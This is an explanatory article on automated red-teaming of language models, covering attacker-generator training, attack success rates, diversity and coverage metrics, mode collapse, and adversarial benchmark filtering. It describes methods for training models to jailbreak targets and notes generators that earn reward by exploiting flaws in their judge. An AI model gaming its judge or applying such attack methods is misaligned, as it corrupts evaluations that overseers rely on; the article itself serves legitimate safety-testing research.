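# Test coverage versus adversarial difficulty in generating evaluation cases for language models

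## What generated test cases are for, and how difficulty and coverage are defined

Developers test language models by giving them inputs, called test cases, and checking the responses for failures such as insults, leaked personal data, false statements, or help with a crime. People used to write most test cases by hand, which is slow and expensive and limits how many there can be. Increasingly, another language model writes them. Developers can set up this second model to concentrate on inputs that make the first model fail often, or to spread its inputs over many kinds of failure, but doing more of one often means doing less of the other.

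### The loop

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe the basic procedure. A generator writes an input, the target model (the model under test) answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a failure. The judge can be a trained classifier, another language model, a person, or a short program, such as one that searches the reply for a social security number. In their main experiment, the target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a much smaller model that they had trained to recognise offensive replies. The generator wrote half a million questions that could open a conversation, and the judge marked the replies to 18,444 of them as offensive.

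Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Many researchers call the generator an attacker or a red-team model. The attack success rate is the share of test cases on which the judge records a failure.

A generator can also learn from the loop, usually through reinforcement learning. The generator produces a test case and receives a numerical reward, typically the judge's score for the target's reply. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring test cases more likely.

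Large developers now run versions of this loop routinely. Anthropic has used a tool named Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates a range of scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied the model, reports results on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models wrote. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the target's training data.

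The loop counts only the judge's verdicts, and judges make mistakes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) lists some replies that its classifier scored as toxic. One of them, with a toxicity probability of 94%, politely tells the user that a language model can't realistically become a doctor. That reply is confused, but most people would not call it toxic. The problem gets worse when the judge's score is also the reward. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) warns that a generator can then earn a high score by finding weaknesses in the judge.

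Let $d(x)$ be the probability that the judge records a failure when the target receives input $x$. It is a probability because most models generate text partly at random, so the same input can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on another. A test case is difficult *for the target* if $d(x)$ is high. The average of $d(x)$ over a set of test cases is the expected attack success rate for that set.

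That average reflects more than the target model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed failure rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for drawing out failures, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how) and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

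### Three reasons to run the tests

A developer worried about deliberate misuse wants to know the worst that an adversary can bring about, and one success may be enough to show it. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that provides usable help with a chemical weapon. A single verified instance can justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. Scores for this purpose should also account for repeated attempts. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapt over a conversation, it gave the model credit at a budget of $n$ attempts only if the model avoided unsafe assistance in all $n$. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 1% of the time, the model would withstand all of 100 attempts with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

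Repairing a model requires test cases that expose as many kinds of failure as possible. The ten-thousandth example of a known fault adds very little. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document for an AI agent to read), points out that successful attacks become training data, so the generator's output determines what the defended model can learn. Any kind of failure the generator doesn't find is left out of that training.

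Then there is the question of how often users will meet a failure. Most users are not adversaries, and the answer depends on the usage distribution: how often each kind of input occurs when real people use the system. Let $u(x)$ be the share of real traffic that consists of input $x$, and $g(x)$ the share of the generator's tests. Then

$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_x u(x)\,d(x), \qquad \text{expected attack success rate} = \sum_x g(x)\,d(x).$$

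The two sums contain the same $d(x)$ and differ only in the weights. Tuning a generator for difficulty shifts $g$ towards inputs where $d$ is high, but there is no reason to expect real traffic to shift the same way. A 40% attack success rate is therefore compatible with a failure rate in use of one in three or one in three million.

OpenAI built one benchmark from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that error rates on this benchmark are "not representative of average production traffic". The same caution applies to tests that involve no attacker. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI measured false statements on prompts it had selected because a model was likely to get them wrong, and it says the results do not show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

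Results on hard tests may not show even whether a new model will fail more or less often in use than the last one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations from an already released OpenAI model, with identifying details removed, and had the next model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as a forecast and checked it against what happened after release. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Forecasts from a set of prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour were correct 54% of the time on the same categories, which is close to chance. Those prompts were also real user inputs, but they were not weighted by how often such inputs occur in use.

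### Diversity is not coverage

Difficulty can belong to a single test case. Diversity and coverage only make sense for a set.

Diversity is how much the test cases in a set differ from one another, whether or not any of them exposes a failure. Coverage is the share of a stated list that the tests reach. If the list has $m$ entries and the tests reach $k$ of them, coverage is $k/m$. The entries may be topics, situations or failure modes. A failure mode is a group of failures that researchers treat as one kind because they share a cause, a technique or a consequence. Any test on a topic reaches that topic, but a test reaches a failure mode only if it exposes a failure of that kind. Someone has to draw up the list, and researchers disagree on what counts as one failure mode.

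Diversity is an unreliable stand-in for coverage, although one can compute it without a list of failure modes. Suppose a chatbot has a single fault: it miscounts days in leap years. A thousand varied questions about mortgages, pregnancies, prison sentences and rail passes could all fail for that one reason, in which case they would cover only one failure mode. Another thousand, equally varied but about poetry, plumbing and the rules of cricket, would cover none.

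When Hong and colleagues made a generator's output more random to widen its range, diversity rose but coverage barely increased. They note that a small set of very dissimilar test cases can score as diverse and still leave out most of the inputs that would make the target model fail.

Attack success rate does not measure coverage either. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a high rate may come from a wide range of vulnerabilities or from one failure pattern that the method triggers repeatedly. *AutoPI* therefore recommends that evaluations report coverage alongside the success rate.

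### Two measures of similarity

Most studies nonetheless report diversity, because it is cheap to compute, and two measures of it recur.

Self-BLEU works on word overlap. BLEU itself is a score from machine translation for how many of the short runs of words in one text also occur in a set of reference texts. Take "What would you do if you were rich?" and "What would you do if you were famous?" Of the seven two-word runs in the rich question, six also occur in the famous one, so the overlap is high. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators, applied BLEU to a generator's own output. Each text in turn is compared with all the others, and Self-BLEU is the average:

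$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\ \text{all } x_j \text{ with } j \neq i\big).$$

A higher Self-BLEU score means less diversity. Identical sentences score 1 and completely different ones score 0, according to *Intent Factored Generation* (2025). Hong and colleagues average over runs of two to five words, while Perez and colleagues take each test case's highest BLEU score against a sample of 1,000 cases. Because implementations differ, it is safer to compare Self-BLEU scores within a study than between studies.

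Word overlap misses paraphrase. "Which medicines are safe for an infant?" and "What drugs can a baby take?" have no word in common and ask nearly the same thing. Mean pairwise embedding distance tries to deal with this. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a separate model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Multi-Novelty* (2025) uses the standard form of the measure, the average over all pairs of one minus that similarity:

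$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big).$$

Here a higher number means more diversity. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) averages only over pairs of attacks that aim at the same harmful behaviour, so a change of subject does not count as a change of approach.

Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of diversity. Beutel and colleagues describe average cosine similarity as the most common measure in the literature, but report that one earlier method's attacks, which had looked diverse by their metrics, were "fairly uniform to the human eye". *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that attacks with varied embeddings may not vary in style or risk category.

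The more basic problem is that both formulas use only the text of the test cases, not the target's replies. Hong and colleagues partly fix this by computing diversity only over test cases whose replies the judge scored above a threshold. This excludes the poetry and plumbing questions, which exposed nothing, but it does not help with the thousand leap-year failures.

### A worked illustration

Difficulty and coverage can differ widely, as in this hypothetical example. A target model has ten failure modes, and two generators each produce 1,000 tests. The tests are independent, and each exposes at most one failure mode.

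| | Narrow generator | Broad generator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per test of exposing mode 1 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Chance per test of exposing each of modes 2 to 10 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 tests | about 801 | 50 |
| Expected number of distinct modes | 1.9 | 9.9 |

The chance that a test fails is $0.80 + 9 \times 0.0001 = 0.8009$ for the narrow generator and $10 \times 0.005 = 0.05$ for the broad one.

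The number of distinct modes takes one more step. If a test exposes a given mode with probability $q$, it misses that mode with probability $1-q$, and all $n$ tests miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. So the chance that at least one test finds the mode is $1-(1-q)^n$. Adding this up over the modes gives the expected number found:

$$E[\text{distinct modes}] = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \big(1-(1-q_i)^n\big).$$

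For the narrow generator, mode 1 contributes practically 1 and each of the other nine contributes $1-0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$, so the total is about $1 + 9 \times 0.095 \approx 1.9$. For the broad generator, each of the ten modes contributes $1-0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$, so the total is about 9.9.

So the generator with sixteen times as many failures finds about a fifth as many kinds. It has a more than 99.9% chance of finding mode 1 in its first five tests, and the other 995 mostly repeat that failure, adding less than one further mode on average. To match the broad generator's 9.9 modes, it would need about 50,000 tests, and the developer would have to sort through about 40,000 failures, almost all of them from mode 1.

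With 21 tests or fewer, the narrow generator also finds more distinct modes, because it reliably finds one and the broad generator has probably found none or one. But the broad generator finds more distinct modes when there are enough tests.

This does not make the broad generator better. Its 1,000 tests expose mode 1 about five times, as often as each of the other modes, so a developer who saw only those results would reasonably conclude that mode 1 is a half-percent problem like the rest. The narrow generator's run shows that someone who knows what to target can trigger it four times in five. This is why Perez and colleagues, who named the two goals, wanted diverse tests for coverage and difficult ones to model adversarial users. They add that finding no failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. If those cases are easy, even a perfect score on a very broad set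 is little evidence that the model can withstand an adversary who keeps rewriting an input until it works.

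## Why a generator rewarded for success produces fewer kinds of test

Training a generator for success tends to make it as lopsided as the narrow one in the ten-mode example, even if nobody designs it to be. Simple arithmetic explains most of the effect.

### Maximising average success

Suppose a generator writes input $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and earns a reward $r(x)$ for it. If the reward is simply the judge's verdict, then $r(x)$ is on average the failure probability $d(x)$. Training for success means choosing $p$ to maximise

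$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x).$$

This is a weighted average, so it is largest when all the weight is on the largest item. If the best input makes the target fail 80% of the time and the runner-up 79%, each test that uses the runner-up instead of the best input lowers the expected number of failures by 0.01. Nothing offsets that reduction, because no term in the sum depends on whether the tests differ from one another.

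Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the result distribution collapse. They point out that better exploration would not prevent it, because a generator that had sampled every possible text evenly would still end up repeating the best one. A perfect judge would not prevent it either. If several inputs tie for best, the generator puts all its probability on those, and its expected reward is the same however it divides the probability among them.

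### What a KL penalty changes

Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

where $p_0(x)$ is the starting model's probability of writing $x$. The divergence is zero if the two models have identical output probabilities, and it grows as the generator concentrates on texts that the starting model would rarely have written. Training now maximises the average reward minus $b$ times the divergence, so $b$ is the price of drifting.

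The best $p$ follows from a short argument, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full. Adding a little probability to $x$ changes the objective at the rate $r(x) - b\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} - b$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every input, because otherwise it would pay to move probability from an input with a low rate to one with a high rate. Solving for $p(x)$ gives

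$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the optimum takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a starting model's questions follow two patterns. Pattern A makes up 1% of its output and causes a failure 80% of the time. Pattern B makes up the other 99% and causes a failure 4% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(0.80-0.04)/b}$. With $b=1$, that factor is about 2, so A rises from 1% to 2% of the output. With $b=0.1$, it is about 2,000, and A rises to 95%.

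| Penalty weight $b$ | Share of pattern A | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | 80% |

Most of the change happens between 0.3 and 0.1, so setting $b$ a little too high barely improves the generator, and setting it a little too low yields almost nothing except pattern A. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the average-reward objective itself creates the pressure to collapse, while the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

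Pattern B may also be varied. Suppose it consists of 99 kinds of question, each making up 1% of the starting model's output and each with its own failure mode. In 1,000 tests, the starting model would produce about 48 failures covering about 34 of the 100 modes. The generator trained with $b=0.1$ would produce about 764 failures covering about three of them.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents complete collapse, because every output that the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. But that probability can be so small that a finite set of tests is unlikely to include the output. With $b=0.05$, the 99 kinds of pattern B question together turn up about once in 40,000 tests.

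The penalty is also one-sided. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, it applies when the model writes things that are unlikely under the starting model, but not when it leaves out things the starting model would have written. Dropping pattern B altogether gives a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. With $b=0.1$, the penalty is 0.46, while the average reward rises by 0.75. If $p$ and $p_0$ were exchanged in the divergence, the penalty for dropping pattern B would be infinite.

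Raising $b$ can hold the model too close to its starting point. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, reports that a much larger penalty delayed collapse but, for this reason, gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method.

Training can even lose variety that the formula would preserve. With a pass/fail reward, all passing outputs earn the same, so their starting proportions should survive. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on bigram models, very simple text models that choose each symbol by looking only at the one before. From eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs always approached 100%, while entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, fell towards zero. A bigram model can't reproduce the ideal distribution exactly, and in these runs training moved it towards valid outputs with little variety.

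### Four ways to write questions

Perez and colleagues encountered this trade-off in 2022 when, in the experiment with the 280-billion-parameter chatbot, they compared four ways of using a language model to generate conversation-opening questions.

In zero-shot generation, the simplest method, the generator continues the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Sampling these continuations produced that experiment's half a million questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them.

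For few-shot generation, they put five of those questions into the prompt as examples to imitate. They picked each example with probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ was the judge's probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. This is the same exponential weighting as in the KL formula, with $b=0.1$. A question that scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one that scored 0.1.

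For supervised learning, they trained the generator to imitate the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, and went through the data only once to preserve variety.

Finally, they trained the supervised model further with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to stop it "collapsing to a single, high-reward generation". They tried three penalty strengths. With the weakest, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, over ten times the zero-shot rate. But 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the generator kept producing versions of one hypothetical question that worked.

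The other methods fell in between. Few-shot generation drew offensive replies more often than zero-shot, with similar diversity (by Self-BLEU). Supervised learning drew them about as often as few-shot, but its questions were less diverse. The researchers also tested 2,598 questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Reinforcement learning with the strongest of the three penalties roughly matched these questions on both measures.

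Zero-shot generation, few-shot generation, reinforcement learning and the human questions formed a Pareto frontier, meaning none of them beat another on both difficulty and diversity. Supervised learning was not on the frontier because its questions were less diverse than those from few-shot generation and only about as difficult. The frontier describes only the methods that Perez and colleagues tried, and a better method could have beaten all of them.

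Sets of questions with similar scores can also contain different kinds of test. About 36% of the questions written by people were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those generated with reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those generated zero-shot. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models were finding different failure modes.

### The same problem in 2026

Training also narrows the range of tests that stronger generators produce. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained generators at Microsoft with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Their best generator succeeded on 90% to 91% of harmful objectives against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five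 turns, but it tended to settle on a few ways of framing its requests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two existing remedies that keep the choice of individual tokens (words or parts of words) more random. One improved diversity slightly but was difficult to tune. The other stabilised the randomness but left the dominant strategy unchanged. This makes sense, because a generator can vary its wording a lot without changing its strategy. They conclude that restoring real variety probably requires a signal about strategies.

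They also trained a target model alongside the generator, and the generator's narrowing may have left gaps in what the target learned. Training cut the attack success rate from 23.7% to 1.7% on the WildGuardTest benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24% on a set of jailbreaks unlike those the target had trained against.

Tava's first study aimed to reproduce this narrowing under more controlled conditions. In each round, the generator trained twice against the current target, then the target trained once on the successful attacks. The generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours and was rewarded only when the judge recorded a success. A KL penalty with a small weight discouraged the generator from drifting far from its starting model. Each of the three runs had 24 generator updates.

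To track variety, Tava used a separate set of 26 behaviours and had the generator write eight attacks for each. Let $D_k(t)$ be the mean pairwise embedding distance between the attacks for behaviour $k$ after $t$ updates. Attack diversity retention is then

$$\text{ADR}(t) = \frac{\sum_k D_k(t)}{\sum_k D_k(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks for each behaviour are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. Tava chose 0.75 as the threshold for calling a generator narrower, and says this is a convention.

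ADR ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded against the original, untrained target rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. In one run ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update before falling, and in another it rose to 1.66 after the second. No run met the criterion for narrowing at the checks after rounds 4 and 8, so an experiment that stopped at round 8 would have missed it.

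Some of the decline occurred because attacks in the first and third runs roughly doubled in length, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which are still well below 1 but no longer clearly below 0.75. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing promising intermediate results, which could make the final figures look more certain than they are.

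ADR doesn't show what kind of narrowing took place. The first and third runs both ended with an ADR of 0.63, but at the end of the first, one of seven strategy families accounted for 79% of the successful attacks. In the third, the largest family accounted for only 32%, and three others had substantial shares.

### Six possible causes

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in the loop where the narrowing begins. The study considered six candidates:

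- The target learns to resist most attacks, which leaves only a few that still work.
- Some attacks simply work better than others, even against a fixed target.
- The reward makes successful attacks more common, so that each round builds on the last.
- Each update uses only a sample of the attacks, and the sample might be unrepresentative.
- A few very large updates might push the generator into a corner.
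- ADR might fall for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as length.

Tava compared three new runs. One repeated the original set-up, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the generator's learning rate (the size of its training steps).

| | Target trained too | Target frozen | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
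| ADR after 24 updates, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Share of attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Share of attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The generator narrowed sooner when the target was frozen, which suggests that the target's learning does not cause the narrowing. After 12 updates, the generator had kept about half of its original diversity with a frozen target and 89% with a changing one. By the 24th update, the two runs were almost equally diverse. A changing target seems only to delay narrowing, perhaps because attacks that used to work stop working.

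The size of that delay is uncertain. The three runs from the first study, which also had a changing target, were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, so 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen run was still well below all of them. But there was only one frozen run, and the new runs with frozen and changing targets already differed by 0.16 after two updates, while their set-ups were still identical.

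The evidence points more towards the second and third candidates. Between the second and twelfth updates, an attack whose closest match in the previous round had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one whose closest match had failed. The difference was the same size when the target was frozen. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general, so a generator that learns from its successes learns from a less varied set than the one it produced.

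Even a small advantage could have a large effect over many rounds. Late in the run with a changing target, attacks that began with the most common four words succeeded 62% of the time, and other attacks succeeded 52% of the time. As a rough model, suppose each update multiplied a pattern's share of the output by its success rate, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. The odds in favour of the better pattern would grow by a factor of 1.19 per update, or about 68 over 24 updates. A pattern that began with 10% of the output would end with 88%. In Tava's run, the most common opening rose from 7–16% of attacks in the middle of training to 83–88% at the end.

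Tava did not measure whether each update made the rewarded attacks more likely, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis. In the three earlier runs, strategies over-represented among successful attacks had little or no tendency to become more common in the next round.

The other possible causes explain less of the loss in diversity. The sampled attacks were about as diverse as the full set, so sampling can't explain it. The run with half the learning rate made only small updates and still lost about 30% of its diversity, so large updates can't be the main cause, although they may have made the frozen run lose diversity sooner. Adjusting for length raised the final ADR by 0.05 to 0.14, so length accounts for part of the loss, and for roughly half of it in the half-rate run.

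A diversity measure based on word overlap, by contrast, showed no narrowing. Attacks on the same behaviour shared few three-word sequences even before training, so the measure started close to its maximum and stayed there.

These results come from one random seed per arm, one judge and one embedding model. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand, so the attacks' apparent improvement may partly reflect what this judge tends to count as a success. Another embedding model might give a different figure for the lost diversity. Each update to the target was small, so a target that learned faster might have had more influence.

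### One pattern per run

A similar result appears in tests of more ordinary failures. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents EMBER, a reinforcement-learning method. One task was to make a target model retract a correct answer after a user wrongly objected to it. EMBER succeeded 45% of the time on average across five targets, while a fixed benchmark for the same behaviour found almost no failures in four of them.

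EMBER had no KL penalty, and its generators tended to converge on a single pattern. On the retraction task, that pattern was one form of objection, which worked about half the time. A generator that learned instead from a large collection of real conversations wrote more varied tests but succeeded only about 10% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also trained separate generators on one example conversation each. The generators converged on different patterns, though some of these rarely worked on other conversations. The pattern a generator settles on therefore depends partly on the example it starts from, and isn't necessarily the only one that works.

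### A result that points the other way

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that, among the generators they trained at NVIDIA, those that succeeded more often also produced more diverse successful attacks. Success therefore does not always come at the expense of variety.

Their set-up supplied much of the variety from outside the generator. A larger model wrote specific examples of each harmful goal and suggested ways of disguising a request. The researchers combined these into 36,220 different prompts, each giving the generator a specific goal and a way to disguise the request. The judge used a separate checklist for each goal, so an attack that worked for one goal would usually earn no reward for another. In earlier training runs with a single goal and a simple automatic detector as the judge, the generators produced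 less complex attacks and more often exploited flaws in the detector.

The best generator raised the success rate on the goals used in training from 34% to 85%. But the untrained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more diverse than those of the best trained generators, so training did reduce diversity. Among the trained generators, the better ones produced more diverse attacks, though this comparison covers only a few models, mainly the best one for each of three training targets. Adding a reward for diversity improved one generator but made another's training collapse.

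These results are compatible with Tava's. Tava followed individual generators during training, without suggesting a strategy in the prompt, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues compared generators that had finished training and gave them a different suggestion each time. A generator that has learned to use many different suggestions successfully will score well on both measures.

### When the conflict is real

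Success and variety conflict when one pattern works much better than the rest. In the example with patterns A and B, a generator that used only A would succeed 80% of the time, while one that used each pattern half the time would succeed 42% of the time. Better search can change that only if it finds another pattern about as good as A. If several patterns work equally well, a generator can use all of them without lowering its success rate, and one that uses only a single pattern loses variety without succeeding more often.

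Tava's late figures are closer to the second case. The dominant opening appeared in about 85% of attacks and succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. Using it in only half the attacks would have lowered the overall success rate from about 60% to 57%. This is a rough estimate, since attacks with different openings may still follow the same strategy. But it suggests that the generator lost a lot of variety for a small gain in success rate.

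Comparing generators at the same success rate gives a more direct test. When between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded, the generator with the changing target had a mean ADR of 0.93, and the one with the frozen target had 0.68. If one generator can succeed that often and keep 93% of its diversity, success alone did not force the other down to 68%. At success rates of 70% and above, the two had similar values, 0.55 and 0.51. Success and diversity may conflict only at high success rates, or both generators may have been searching badly in the same way. With one run of each kind, and between one and four measurements per run in the 40–50% range, there is too little data to tell.

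An experiment by Huang and colleagues also gives direct evidence that search can be weak. Having the generator state a general strategy before writing its message raised the success rate from about 40% to almost 80%. The target and the reward were unchanged, so the original generator had been missing attacks it was capable of writing.

The effect on variety also depends on what counts as success. After eight updates, Tava's generator with the changing target could beat the untrained target on 92% of behaviours given eight attempts at each, and its attacks were more diverse than before training. Variety can help when only one attempt has to work. Suppose an attack works on 60% of behaviours and always gets the same result on a given behaviour. Using it eight times still beats only 60% of them, but adding a second attack that independently works on 50% raises the total to 80%. A reward that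 scores each attack separately would still favour eight copies of the first attack.

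## What happens when a benchmark keeps only the questions models fail

Developers can also make a test set harder without training a generator. They collect a large pool of questions, run one or more models on it, and keep only the questions those models get wrong. Researchers call this adversarial filtering, and they call the models used to filter the questions adversary models. Filtering can reduce coverage, although its range of questions doesn't narrow over time as a trained generator's does, because a filter doesn't learn from its successes. It also tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong.

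### Removing easy questions

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a large set of commonsense puzzles and an influential filter, AFLite. The filter was meant to remove accidental clues that let a model find the right answer without doing the task. In natural language inference (NLI), for example, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. If writers often used words such as "nobody" in the contradictions, a model could guess many labels from the second sentence alone.

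Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, set out the algorithm in full:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn every remaining question into a vector.
2. Split the questions at random. Train a simple classifier on one part, using only the vectors, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with many different splits.
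3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores are above a threshold.
5. Start again from step 2 with the remaining questions. Stop when too few questions pass the threshold or when the set has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

If the classifiers predict a question's label correctly nine times out of ten, the question scores 0.9 and would be a candidate for removal at a threshold of 0.75.

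On SNLI, a large NLI dataset, AFLite kept 182,000 of 550,000 training examples. Model accuracy fell from 92% on the original data to 62% on the filtered data, while human accuracy stayed high. On one test designed to catch models that rely on superficial similarities between sentences, a model trained only on the filtered examples scored 46%, compared with 28% for one trained on the full dataset. This improvement would be hard to explain if the filter had kept mostly mislabelled examples. On several other tests, though, filtering made little difference or slightly lowered the score.

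### Writing questions until a model errs

People can also write new questions and immediately see whether the adversary model answers each one correctly, with an incentive to keep trying until it doesn't. Adversarial NLI, a dataset from 2020, was built this way in three rounds. The adversary was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, both small by today's standards. Before each new round, researchers trained the adversary on the questions from earlier rounds, so writers had to find new weaknesses.

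In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models only on older NLI data, then tested them on Adversarial NLI. About half did no better than chance on the first-round questions. On the later rounds, most were at chance, and only the largest models of one family did better. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on those rounds, but people had written the questions to defeat a version of that model, so its score doesn't show that it is worse at the task than guessing.

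### Eighteen adversaries compared

Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of adversary matters by applying AFLite to the evaluation questions of four datasets, two for NLI and two for multiple-choice commonsense reasoning. They used 18 language models as adversaries, one at a time, and tested all 18 on each filtered set. They trained the filter's classifiers only on training questions, so the evaluation questions did not influence the filter.

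Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one NLI dataset before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The commonsense datasets also became harder, but most models still scored far above chance.

The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, especially on the NLI data. Some of this is noise. After filtering with strong adversaries, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45%, so adjacent models in the ranking were on average about 0.6 percentage points apart. With 1,000 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is enough to reorder them.

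Noise is only part of the explanation, because the filter also put the adversary at a disadvantage. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. A developer that filters with its own model will therefore tend to underrate it when comparing it with a competitor's.

Finally, the filter tended to keep questions on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each NLI evaluation question, and the dataset's creators had accepted it if at least three agreed. Agreement on the surviving questions was lower when the adversary was stronger. Questions that the filter removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model was the adversary. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They point out that contested questions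 can still be valuable if models have to predict how human answers are distributed, but a single "correct" label hides that distribution.

### Why wrong answers accumulate

Some concentration of bad labels is unavoidable. Suppose a share $e$ of the questions in the pool have a wrong official answer, and a model answers a share $a$ of the sound questions correctly. Suppose also that the model's answer to a faulty question always counts as an error. The filter then keeps all the faulty questions but only a share $1-a$ of the sound ones, so the share of the pool that it keeps is

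$$K = e + (1-e)(1-a),$$

and the faulty share of the new test is $e/K$.

With 10,000 questions, of which 300 (3%) have wrong answers, the results are:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 300 | 6% |
| 90% | 970 | 300 | 24% |
| 97% | 291 | 300 | 51% |
| 99% | 97 | 300 | 76% |

Filtering with a better model leaves a higher proportion of faulty questions, because it removes more of the sound ones. Keeping only the questions that several models all fail has the same effect. If two models are each 90% accurate on sound questions and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of those questions. The faulty share is then 76%, the same as with a single model that is 99% accurate. Real models share many mistakes, so the increase would be smaller in practice.

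The formula also shows that filtering is fairly safe when few of the original labels are wrong and the filter keeps a sizable share of the examples. AFLite kept a third of the SNLI examples, so if 3% of the original labels had been wrong, at most 9% of the remaining labels could have been wrong.

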